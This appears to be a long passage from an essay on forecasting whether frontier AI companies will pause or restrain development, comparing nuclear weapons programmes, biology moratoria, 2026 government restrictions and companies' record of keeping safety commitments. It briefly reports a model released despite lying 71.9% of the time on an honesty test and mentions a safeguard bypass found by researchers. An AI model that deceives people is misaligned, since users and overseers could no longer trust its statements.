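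| Reference class | Stopped before acquiring weapons | Stopped, including South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| 31 states that explored the idea | 19, or 61% | 20, or 65% |
| 17 states that launched a programme | 6, or 35% | 7, or 41% |
| 16 states, on the lower count | 5, or 31% | 6, or 38% |

The claim that most countries gave up the bomb relies on the first row, which includes many countries that never had much to give up. The frontier AI companies are well past exploring, so the second row is a closer match. Even that row may overstate how likely they are to stop, because they already sell working models. The ten states that acquired weapons have held them for somewhat over 500 state-years in total, and one dismantled its weapons, a rate of about 0.2% a year. If the 17 programmes ran for an average of ten years each, which is only a guess, six stops would be about 3.5% a year. The rate of giving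 up therefore seems to fall steeply once the technology works.

The reasons for stopping also limit what the class can predict. Iraq's programme ended with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections afterwards. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan into dropping theirs, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West. In all four cases a more powerful government wanted the programme to end. These cases are decent evidence about what happens when a strong outside party demands a halt, but we can't infer much from them about whether an organisation will stop voluntarily.

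Weapons programmes have also paused without ending, which is more like a pause in AI training. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, while they negotiated over a test ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. So bitter rivals can pause together when each can detect the other's tests, but outsiders can't detect a training run nearly as reliably as a nuclear explosion.

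### Whether staff objections stop a programme

The United States built the atomic bomb largely because its scientists feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, concluded that he no longer had a reason to be there, and left. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, continued after he left.

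The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report. They warned of an arms race and urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place instead of using it on Japan without warning. Days later, a panel of four senior scientists, including the Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The army tested a bomb on 16 July and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August.

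The Franck Report objected to one use of the bomb but did not ask anybody to stop building it. Hardly any of the other scientists at the Chicago laboratory wanted to stop either. When the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists in July, about 2% wanted to keep the bomb out of the war and as secret as possible. Most of the rest wanted some kind of demonstration first. A forecaster who reads an open letter from AI company staff should check what it asks for, because many more people will sign a letter against a particular customer or use than will ask their employer to stop.

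Staff objections had little effect in 1945, for reasons that only partly apply to AI companies. The government paid for everything, secrecy kept the dispute from the public, and a physicist who resigned had no rival bomb project to join. AI researchers can move to a competitor within days, which is why more than 700 OpenAI employees were able to reverse a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave for Microsoft.

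Employees have also changed a company's dealings with the military. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Maven was worth very little to Google compared with its advertising business, so the case is weaker evidence of what employees could do about a contract or model that their company depended on for revenue.

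On this evidence, a resignation on moral grounds should barely change a forecast that a project will continue. Forecasters should adjust a lot for a credible threat to quit by a large share of irreplaceable staff, whether those staff want the project to continue or stop. No employees are yet known to have made such a threat to stop a model's development or release.

### Lists of technologies that nobody built

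Two researchers have argued that technological restraint is more common than people think. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, listed examples in a 2022 essay on slowing down AI, including human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic modification of people. She also discusses such restraint in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, makes a similar case in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb proposed by Edward Teller that would have had about 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

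Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint and says many need much more analysis. This list and Grace's are good evidence that people sometimes give up useful technologies. They don't provide a base rate, because Grace and Maas looked for cases of restraint and did not count the technologies that people went on to build.

Maas argues that there is a bias in the opposite direction. Historians write about weapons that somebody built, and cancelled proposals often survive only as footnotes, so we probably underestimate how often people held back. This is a fair point about the number of cases of restraint, but it doesn't help us count the total number of technologies, which should also include forgotten ones that somebody built and sold.

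The reasons for restraint are just as hard to establish. President Kennedy cancelled the American nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961, partly because of its cost and risks and partly because long-range missiles could do the job more cheaply. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers' belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. If a technology was abandoned because a better alternative came along, its history is weak evidence about whether a company will hold back a product that works and sells.

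Maas doesn't expect the history to transfer neatly to AI. He thinks a single party was more likely to abandon a technology when it needed a long development effort with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers the first two conditions missing or weak for AI. Public dislike has grown since he wrote, and polls now find most Americans wary of AI, though they still use it.

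Bleek's dataset has much less of this selection problem, because it includes every state known to have explored nuclear weapons, whatever it did next. A forecaster who wants a rate of technological restraint should start with this dataset and use the lists by Grace and Maas for ideas about causes.

### Owners, customers and rivals

Private investors own most of the frontier AI industry. A government can run a weapons programme at a loss for decades if it believes the weapon is necessary, whereas an AI company that loses its investors' confidence will soon be unable to pay for computing power. This dependence on investors makes AI companies more fragile than weapons programmes. It also gives their managers a reason to keep going that Oppenheimer never had, because stopping could ruin the company.

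Frontier AI companies also have many paying customers. The Manhattan Project had only one, the US government, which also owned it. If the government had decided against the bomb in May 1945, the project would have ended. No single customer can end OpenAI's or Google's AI work this way, though losing one can hurt the company.

The presence of several rivals in one country may matter most. Stopping the only US atomic bomb project would have left the country without a bomb, but at least five US companies train large models, so the government can restrict any one of them and keep the technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made a similar point in February 2026 when he told Anthropic's representatives that his department had many other vendors. A government should therefore be readier to restrict one AI company than to close a national weapons programme. Rivals also matter to a company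 thinking of pausing on its own, since its customers have many other vendors too.

### State action in 2026

The weapons class becomes the better one when a government, and not the company, decides the outcome. In 2026 this began to happen regularly.

Hegseth made the remark during a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might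 invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. He never carried out the threat to compel it.

Anthropic sued under two different laws, with different results. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the record contained no reason to think the company would sabotage its own models. It also said the department was free to choose its suppliers. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports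 that an undersecretary soon announced that the designation was still in force. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a separate procurement law.

The Pentagon didn't wait for either ruling. By June it had finished about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In April, the appeals court had declined to suspend the exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war, as MeriTalk reports. A forecaster should expect courts to defer to the government when it cites an active conflict. For a question that resolves within a few months, officials' immediate actions matter more than who eventually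 wins in court.

The dispute also shows that a vague question could be very misleading. "Will the government force Anthropic to change its terms?" resolves no, because the company kept both restrictions and lost the business. The answer to "Will the government stop using Claude?" would be close to yes for the Pentagon, but the district court wrote in August that officials were discussing using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in several sensitive settings.

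The second intervention was faster. On 12 June, an export control directive barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only days after their release. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and cites an official who confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department.

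Officials were worried because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone discover software flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without it. By late June the government had cleared some access to Mythos 5, and Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary said that Anthropic had worked with officials on the risks. Fable 5 was generally available again by 1 July, but ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only for a group of American organisations that the government had approved.

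In the same weeks, OpenAI temporarily limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, traces this to an executive order of 2 June, which told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a process for companies to submit unreleased models. The government can examine a model for up to 30 days before its release. Taking part is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary in name only, and says the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it.

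A company that has seen a rival's best models suddenly become unavailable has a strong reason to cooperate with the government. About 90% seems a reasonable starting probability that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will show its next major model to the government before release. But the judge may be unable to resolve the question, because neither the company nor the government has to announce that this happened.

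In 2026 the US government publicly restricted who could use a frontier company's models three times: the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, the export control order and the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol. Observing five companies from January to early December gives about 4.6 company-years, so a crude rate is 0.65 restrictions per company-year. No comparable American restriction is publicly known from 2023 to 2025, and including those years lowers the rate to 3 in 19.6 company-years, or 0.15. If restrictions arrive independently, a given company's chance of facing at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.65), or 48%, at the first rate and 14% at the second.

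The higher figure is probably more accurate for 2027, because the order and the export control powers behind two of the three restrictions are still in place. But all three applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, and two of them to a company that had publicly quarrelled with the administration. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes federal policy as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. When officials act this way, a company's relations with them deserve more weight than any average across companies.

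Governments can push a technology forward as well as restrain it. At one meeting Hegseth threatened both to shut Anthropic out and to make it supply more than it wanted to, and the US government continued the Manhattan Project after the original danger had passed. A forecaster who expects more government involvement should widen her range for when models will be released, but shouldn't automatically raise the chance that companies will stop training them. If the forecast is about a company's own decision, a halt ordered by officials wouldn't count as a training pause.

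### Three scientific moratoria

Scientists have sometimes paused their work before any accident happened, as a safety-minded AI company would have to do. The three best-known pauses were all in biology.

| Paused work | Who called the pause | Length | Who complied | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | A committee of scientists led by Paul Berg, July 1974 | 7 months | Apparently every laboratory | The Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules |
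| Making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible | 39 flu researchers, January 2012 | 1 year | The signatories, who led the field | The researchers, once several governments had set conditions for the work |
| Making influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | The US government, October 2014 | 3 years and 2 months | Laboratories with federal money | A new federal review process |

The 1974 pause is usually named after Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where it ended. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species, and Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment, including that one. Nobody could enforce the request, but no laboratory is known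 to have ignored it. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that depended on the risk, though they kept a few experiments off limits.

The bird flu pause began after two teams, one in Rotterdam and one led from Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The leading researchers promised to stop for 60 days so that governments could discuss the risks, but they ended up stopping for a year. Those with American funding had to wait longer, until new federal rules were in place.

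In 2014 the US government stopped funding a broader set of experiments, after workers at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause halted about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted roughly half of them. Laboratories abroad with other funding could continue.

Like the lists by Grace and Maas, these three successes don't give a base rate. Other appeals failed. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until certain safety conditions were met. In 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of two. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to spend six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed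 it, including Elon Musk, who was setting up a new AI company at the time, but no leading company announced that it would comply.

The people who called the pauses in 1974 and 2012 would otherwise have done the experiments themselves, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter were not training frontier models. A joint announcement by the heads of several AI companies would therefore be much stronger evidence of a coming pause than another letter from outsiders, however many people signed it.

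Three cases are also too few to show much about how long pauses last, but all three ended once someone had written new rules, and the only one with a fixed term overran it by ten months. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5, by contrast, lasted less than three weeks. Customers were waiting for that model, whereas nobody was losing $1 billion a month while biologists debated the ferret experiments.

### Why pausing was cheaper for biologists

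A biologist's main reward is credit for publishing first. If every laboratory stops on the same day, none gains an advantage over the others, and a scientist who cheats can't get credit without publishing evidence of the cheating. Journals can also refuse the paper. Frontier AI companies now publish little about how they train their models, and they earn money from a model whether or not they explain it. A rival could therefore break an agreement to pause and still profit, and there is a good chance that nobody would find out for months.

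Public funding also made research easier to halt. The National Institutes of Health could stop a project by writing a letter, and the researcher usually kept a salary and had other experiments to run. No public agency pays for Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due within a year. If a fifth of that paid for computers used in training, a 30-day halt would take about $1.2 billion of computing away from its intended use. Unlike a flu laboratory with an idle ferret room, the company could recover part of this by using the computers to serve customers, but it would still lose a month to its competitors.

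Commercial stakes were low at the time of Asilomar, partly because of lucky timing. Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA in November 1974, during the moratorium, so someone already saw the technique's commercial potential. But Genentech, the first company to build a business on it, started only in 1976. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in public institutions have to act early, because it will be too late once corporate scientists dominate a field. By that standard, the time for an AI equivalent of Asilomar passed some years ago.

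OpenAI's history fits Berg's argument. In February 2019, when it was still close to a research institute and had almost nothing to sell, it announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might misuse it. It released smaller versions in stages and the full one in November. A forecaster using research institutes as the reference class would have done well that year. Within four years, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, gained a large commercial partner and entered a race with Google.

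The biologists' pauses resemble AI pauses in one way, which is that both can be narrow. The biologists stopped only a few kinds of experiment, so they gave up less than if they had paused the whole field. An AI company can likewise halt one training run, or delay one dangerous capability, and go on selling everything else. The training pauses that AI companies made in 2026 are closer precedents for this than the biology moratoria. Where there are too few of them to settle a forecast, the moratoria justify slightly raising the estimated probability of a pause that is narrow, that rivals join and that costs no existing revenue, but not that of a long halt by one company acting alone.

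## The AI companies' own record of keeping commitments

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which for a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is the promises these companies have already made. They have made enough since 2023 to count how many were kept. The rates of keeping them range from 14% to 80%, mostly because the promises differ so much in kind. The companies usually publish what they said they would, but they have tended to rewrite promises that would require them to hold back a model.

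### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), report publicly on what the models can do, and protect the models' weights, the learned numbers a thief could use to run a copy.

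In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, between two and seven for each commitment. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies met each indicator, and accepted only material that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

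The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Each scored at least 60%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped its members. But they also build the largest models, so the commitments suited them better than they suited Palantir or Salesforce.

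These scores measure public disclosure, and a zero need not be a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required a company to publish anything. A company could protect its weights very well and say nothing about it, perhaps because a description of its defences would help thieves. That may explain part of the worst result, a mean of 17% for protecting weights, with 11 companies on zero. (The paper also gives this mean as 22.9%, but that can't be right. With 11 zeros and no full marks, the other five companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.)

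High scores can mislead too. The mean score for labelling AI-generated sound and images, including with watermarks, was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produce either and mostly got full marks for that reason. All 16 companies got credit for reporting what their models can do, which they also do to advertise them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material. As with Responsible Care, the scores don't measure whether the promise changed what any company did.

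OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together met 72 of their 90 indicators, or 80%. That is a reasonable starting point for a question such as "Will the company have published evidence, within 18 months, that it did this specific thing?" They met only five of nine indicators for protecting model weights, so a lower starting point makes sense for questions about security, unless the judge can see more than the company publishes.

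### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Freshfields, a law firm, lists two promises that are especially useful to a forecaster. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, with thresholds for intolerable risk, before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Unlike the first promise, the second has no deadline and may never be tested.

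Based on the list of published frameworks in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of the 16 signatories (56%) had a complete framework by the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI met the deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders and published a fuller version six months late. Counting the draft raises the rate to 63%.

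The rate of kept commitments also depends on which companies are counted. The number of signatories later grew to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and 12 of them eventually published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their frameworks before they signed, so keeping the promise took them almost no extra work. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counts 13 other signatories that still had to write one. Six of those did so on time, or 46%.

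The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, applied a stricter standard and found that most signatories had failed at least one component of the commitment. It counted Meta as failing, although Meta had published a framework a week before the deadline. Asking whether a company has published a document can therefore give a different answer from asking whether the document contains everything the company promised.

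*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later graded the content of 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

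These grades measure how much a company promised, not whether it kept its promises. Companies with low grades can have promises that are easier to keep. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and a company can hardly break a promise worded that way. A forecaster who only counts broken promises will therefore rate the vaguest companies as the most reliable.

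xAI's framework of August 2025 contained a rule precise enough to break. It barred the company from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. The company's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%.

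### How the safety frameworks changed

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that AI companies had weakened their safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) were both based on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The institute found that these four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached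 a danger threshold.

Of the five companies that had published a full framework, four weakened a pause pledge, and the fifth, xAI, weakened other promises. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no full framework and so had little to weaken, which makes four out of nine the wrong rate to use. The institute campaigns for slower AI development and organised the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause. It also keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed. But anyone can check the claim about pause pledges without the grades, by comparing the old and new texts.

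Anthropic's change was the most explicit. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

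Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't show that they were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness.
- A single company might find the safeguards for the highest levels impossible to achieve.

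The policy also says that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes the company's chief scientist, who told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Whether Anthropic broke a promise is debatable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving the personal views of an Anthropic staff member, points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. So the question "Will Anthropic violate its policy?" would probably have resolved no, while "Will Anthropic still promise to pause in March 2026?" would certainly also have resolved no. A forecaster who cares about the promise should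 ask the second question.

The new version dropped an open-ended restraint, but it also added obligations. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. A strict definition of weakening, which counts only revisions that loosen some rule and tighten none, would therefore exclude the best-known retreat from a safety framework so far.

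OpenAI had introduced a similar escape clause in April 2025, when it revised its December 2023 Preparedness Framework. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now relax its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying that other policies would deal with it, and Stelling and colleagues note that the revised framework omits an earlier programme for finding new kinds of risk. OpenAI said the revision sharpened its focus on the most serious dangers, which is a plausible reason to cut categories but doesn't explain the clause about rivals.

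The following table lists the known revisions by the five American frontier companies that loosened something.

| Company | Date | What it loosened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Narrowed its promise to protect models from theft by insiders |
| xAI | August 2025 | Dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards; changed "would" to "may" |
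| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May justify a release by how little risk it adds to that from competitors |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause unilaterally |
| Meta | By June 2026 | Weakened its pause pledge |

Most of these revisions also tightened other rules. Google DeepMind, for example, added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks in the same version that removed a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

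By early December 2026, the five companies had had frameworks for a total of about 12.4 company-years. They had loosened them six times, or 0.48 times per company-year. If loosenings occur independently, the chance that a given company loosens something in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.48), or 38%. All six came after the start of 2025, and counting only the 9.4 company-years since then raises the chance to 47%. With only six events, the 95% interval around the 38% figure runs from 16% to 65%. Both figures could also be too low. The changelog in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since the first version, four of them after February, and this count treats six of the eight as neutral.

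The rate may not stay constant either. A company can drop a pause pledge only once, so the biggest loosenings may be over. On the other hand, California's SB 53 gives large developers a reason to loosen rules they expect to break. Since January 2026 it has required them to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a company can avoid the fine by changing the rule first. According to Gallagher, Anthropic kept its detailed policy out of the law's scope by publishing a separate, much thinner framework to comply with SB 53.

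### Responses to outside evaluations

Companies also have to decide what to do when someone else finds a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, reviews 449 evaluations of frontier models by government institutes, academics and specialist organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The evaluations contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks, and 179 met the reviewers' criteria for significant risk.

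In 154 of the 179 cases (86%), the reviewers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company announced a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the finding that prompted it. Governments did little more, with policy documents addressing 40 of the 211 hazards and only one case leading to binding action.

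The 14% is a lower bound on how often companies fix the weaknesses, because a company might fix one quietly to avoid telling attackers where to look, or fix it in the next model without saying who found it. The figure is right for a question that resolves yes only if the company publicly credits the evaluation. It is of little use for "Will the problem still be there in six months?", where a forecaster would do better to find out how often evaluators who retest a model find the same fault.

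The companies had also not promised to answer every finding, so the review measures how they behave when they have no obligation to respond. This makes it a useful warning about agreements that require outside testing without specifying what must happen afterwards.

### Turning the record into base rates

It is better to sort these cases by what the company promised and use only the ones that match the question, because an average of all of them would be meaningless.

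| What the company might do | Cases counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a document by a date | Original Seoul signatories with a complete framework on time | 9 of 16, or 56% |
| Deliver a document by a date | The same, for the five American frontier companies | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Publish evidence of a specific action | White House indicators for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 72 of 90, or 80% |
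| Keep an open-ended restraint in force | Pause pledges not weakened by June 2026, same five companies | At most 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Announce a fix for a problem that outsiders found | Significant findings in the Belfer Center's review | 25 of 179, or 14% |

Suppose a frontier company promises to publish a report by 30 June. The second row suggests about an 80% chance that it will, but four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate between 28% and 99%, so the figure needs support from other reference classes. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports another promise of this kind, a White House accord of September 2026 under which six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

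The restraint row needs more care because it measures how long pledges last, not whether companies obey them. A company can avoid breaking a pledge by rewriting it before it becomes burdensome. To forecast whether a company will hold back a model under its framework next year, a forecaster needs two probabilities: that the restraint will still be in the text when it matters, and that the company will then follow it. The table helps estimate only the first. If the first is 60% and the second is 50%, the chance that the company will hold back the model is 30%.

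Companies do carry out some conditional promises. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model, as its policy required, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It could still release the model, and it later described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. The same framework may contain a promise to add a safeguard and a promise to stop, but the first usually requires the company to give up far less, so keeping it is weak evidence that the company would keep the second.

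Whether a company has kept a commitment can also depend on who interprets it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against such a model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher reports that two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous. Before the release, nobody had the authority to decide which interpretation was correct.

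The vaguest promises are best left out of the count. For example, the White House text commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues found evidence of this only at Google and Inflection, but that doesn't show that the other 14 companies failed to do it. A promise is clear enough to include if two people working separately would agree on what counts as keeping it. Leaving out the vague ones won't necessarily change the rate much. Without the four indicators from the trust and safety commitment, OpenAI's score rises only from 83% to 85%.

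### Few companies, and not independent ones

The 90 indicators behind the 80% figure come from three companies that influence one another. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. The companies' escape clauses now link them more directly, because when one company lowers its safeguards, its rivals can cite that as a reason to lower theirs. The six loosenings all happened within about 14 months, as one would expect if the companies were responding to each other or to the same pressures.

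A standard formula treats n cases with an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent cases. With five companies and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5 / 3, or fewer than two. Nobody knows the true correlation, but even at 0.2 the five companies are equivalent to fewer than three independent cases. A forecaster who has watched all five weaken their frameworks has therefore learned less about what a sixth would do than they would have from five independent cases. The correlation also makes it more likely that either several companies will loosen their rules in the same year or none will.

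The companies have also changed since they made their early promises. Anthropic was a small private company when it wrote its pause pledge, and it is now a listed one with much more revenue. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in, but the pressure has presumably grown with the company's revenue. xAI has a new owner, which now decides which of the company's old promises still apply.

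Some changes make promises harder to keep, but governments, journalists and, in Anthropic's case, shareholders also watch these companies far more closely than they did in 2023, so a missed deadline would be more embarrassing. This scrutiny should make companies more likely to meet dated commitments, which outsiders can check, but should have much less effect on promised restraints on models that outsiders haven't seen. It seems sensible to give the record since 2025 more weight than the earlier one, and to reconsider a company's record whenever it changes its chief executive, its owner or its main source of money.

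By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if their competitors did so too. The Future of Life Institute points out that they didn't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide. The companies can't break this promise until their competitors agree to stop, so it can go unbroken for years. That shouldn't count as keeping a promise when someone next calculates how often the companies keep their commitments.

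## Combining reference classes that disagree

In Noam Wasserman's data, founders of young American start-ups lost the top job at a rate of about 21% a year. Boards of the largest American listed firms force out their chief executives in about 3.3% of company-years. OpenAI is no longer a young start-up but isn't listed either, so a forecaster could reasonably give both rates some weight.

When reference classes give widely different estimates, the forecaster can pick one class, average several, or start with a broad class and adjust the estimate using a few closer cases.

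### Picking one class

*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) gives the example of a lawsuit in which a woman who developed cancer after a chemical spill tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers estimate her background risk from women under fifty with no family history of cancer, and the defence points out that she smokes. Intuition would let a jury reject an absurd class, such as women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive red sedans, but it is little help in choosing between the plausible classes that lawyers offer to favour their clients.

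Cheng's answer is to treat each class as a statistical model. A very narrow class is like a curve that wiggles through every data point. It fits the noise in the old data and so predicts new data badly. A very broad class is like a straight line through points that clearly bend. Statisticians already have formulas for trading fit against complexity, and the best known is the Akaike information criterion:

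AIC = 2r − 2 ln L

Here r is the number of separate rates the model estimates, and L is the probability the model gives to what happened. A lower score is better.

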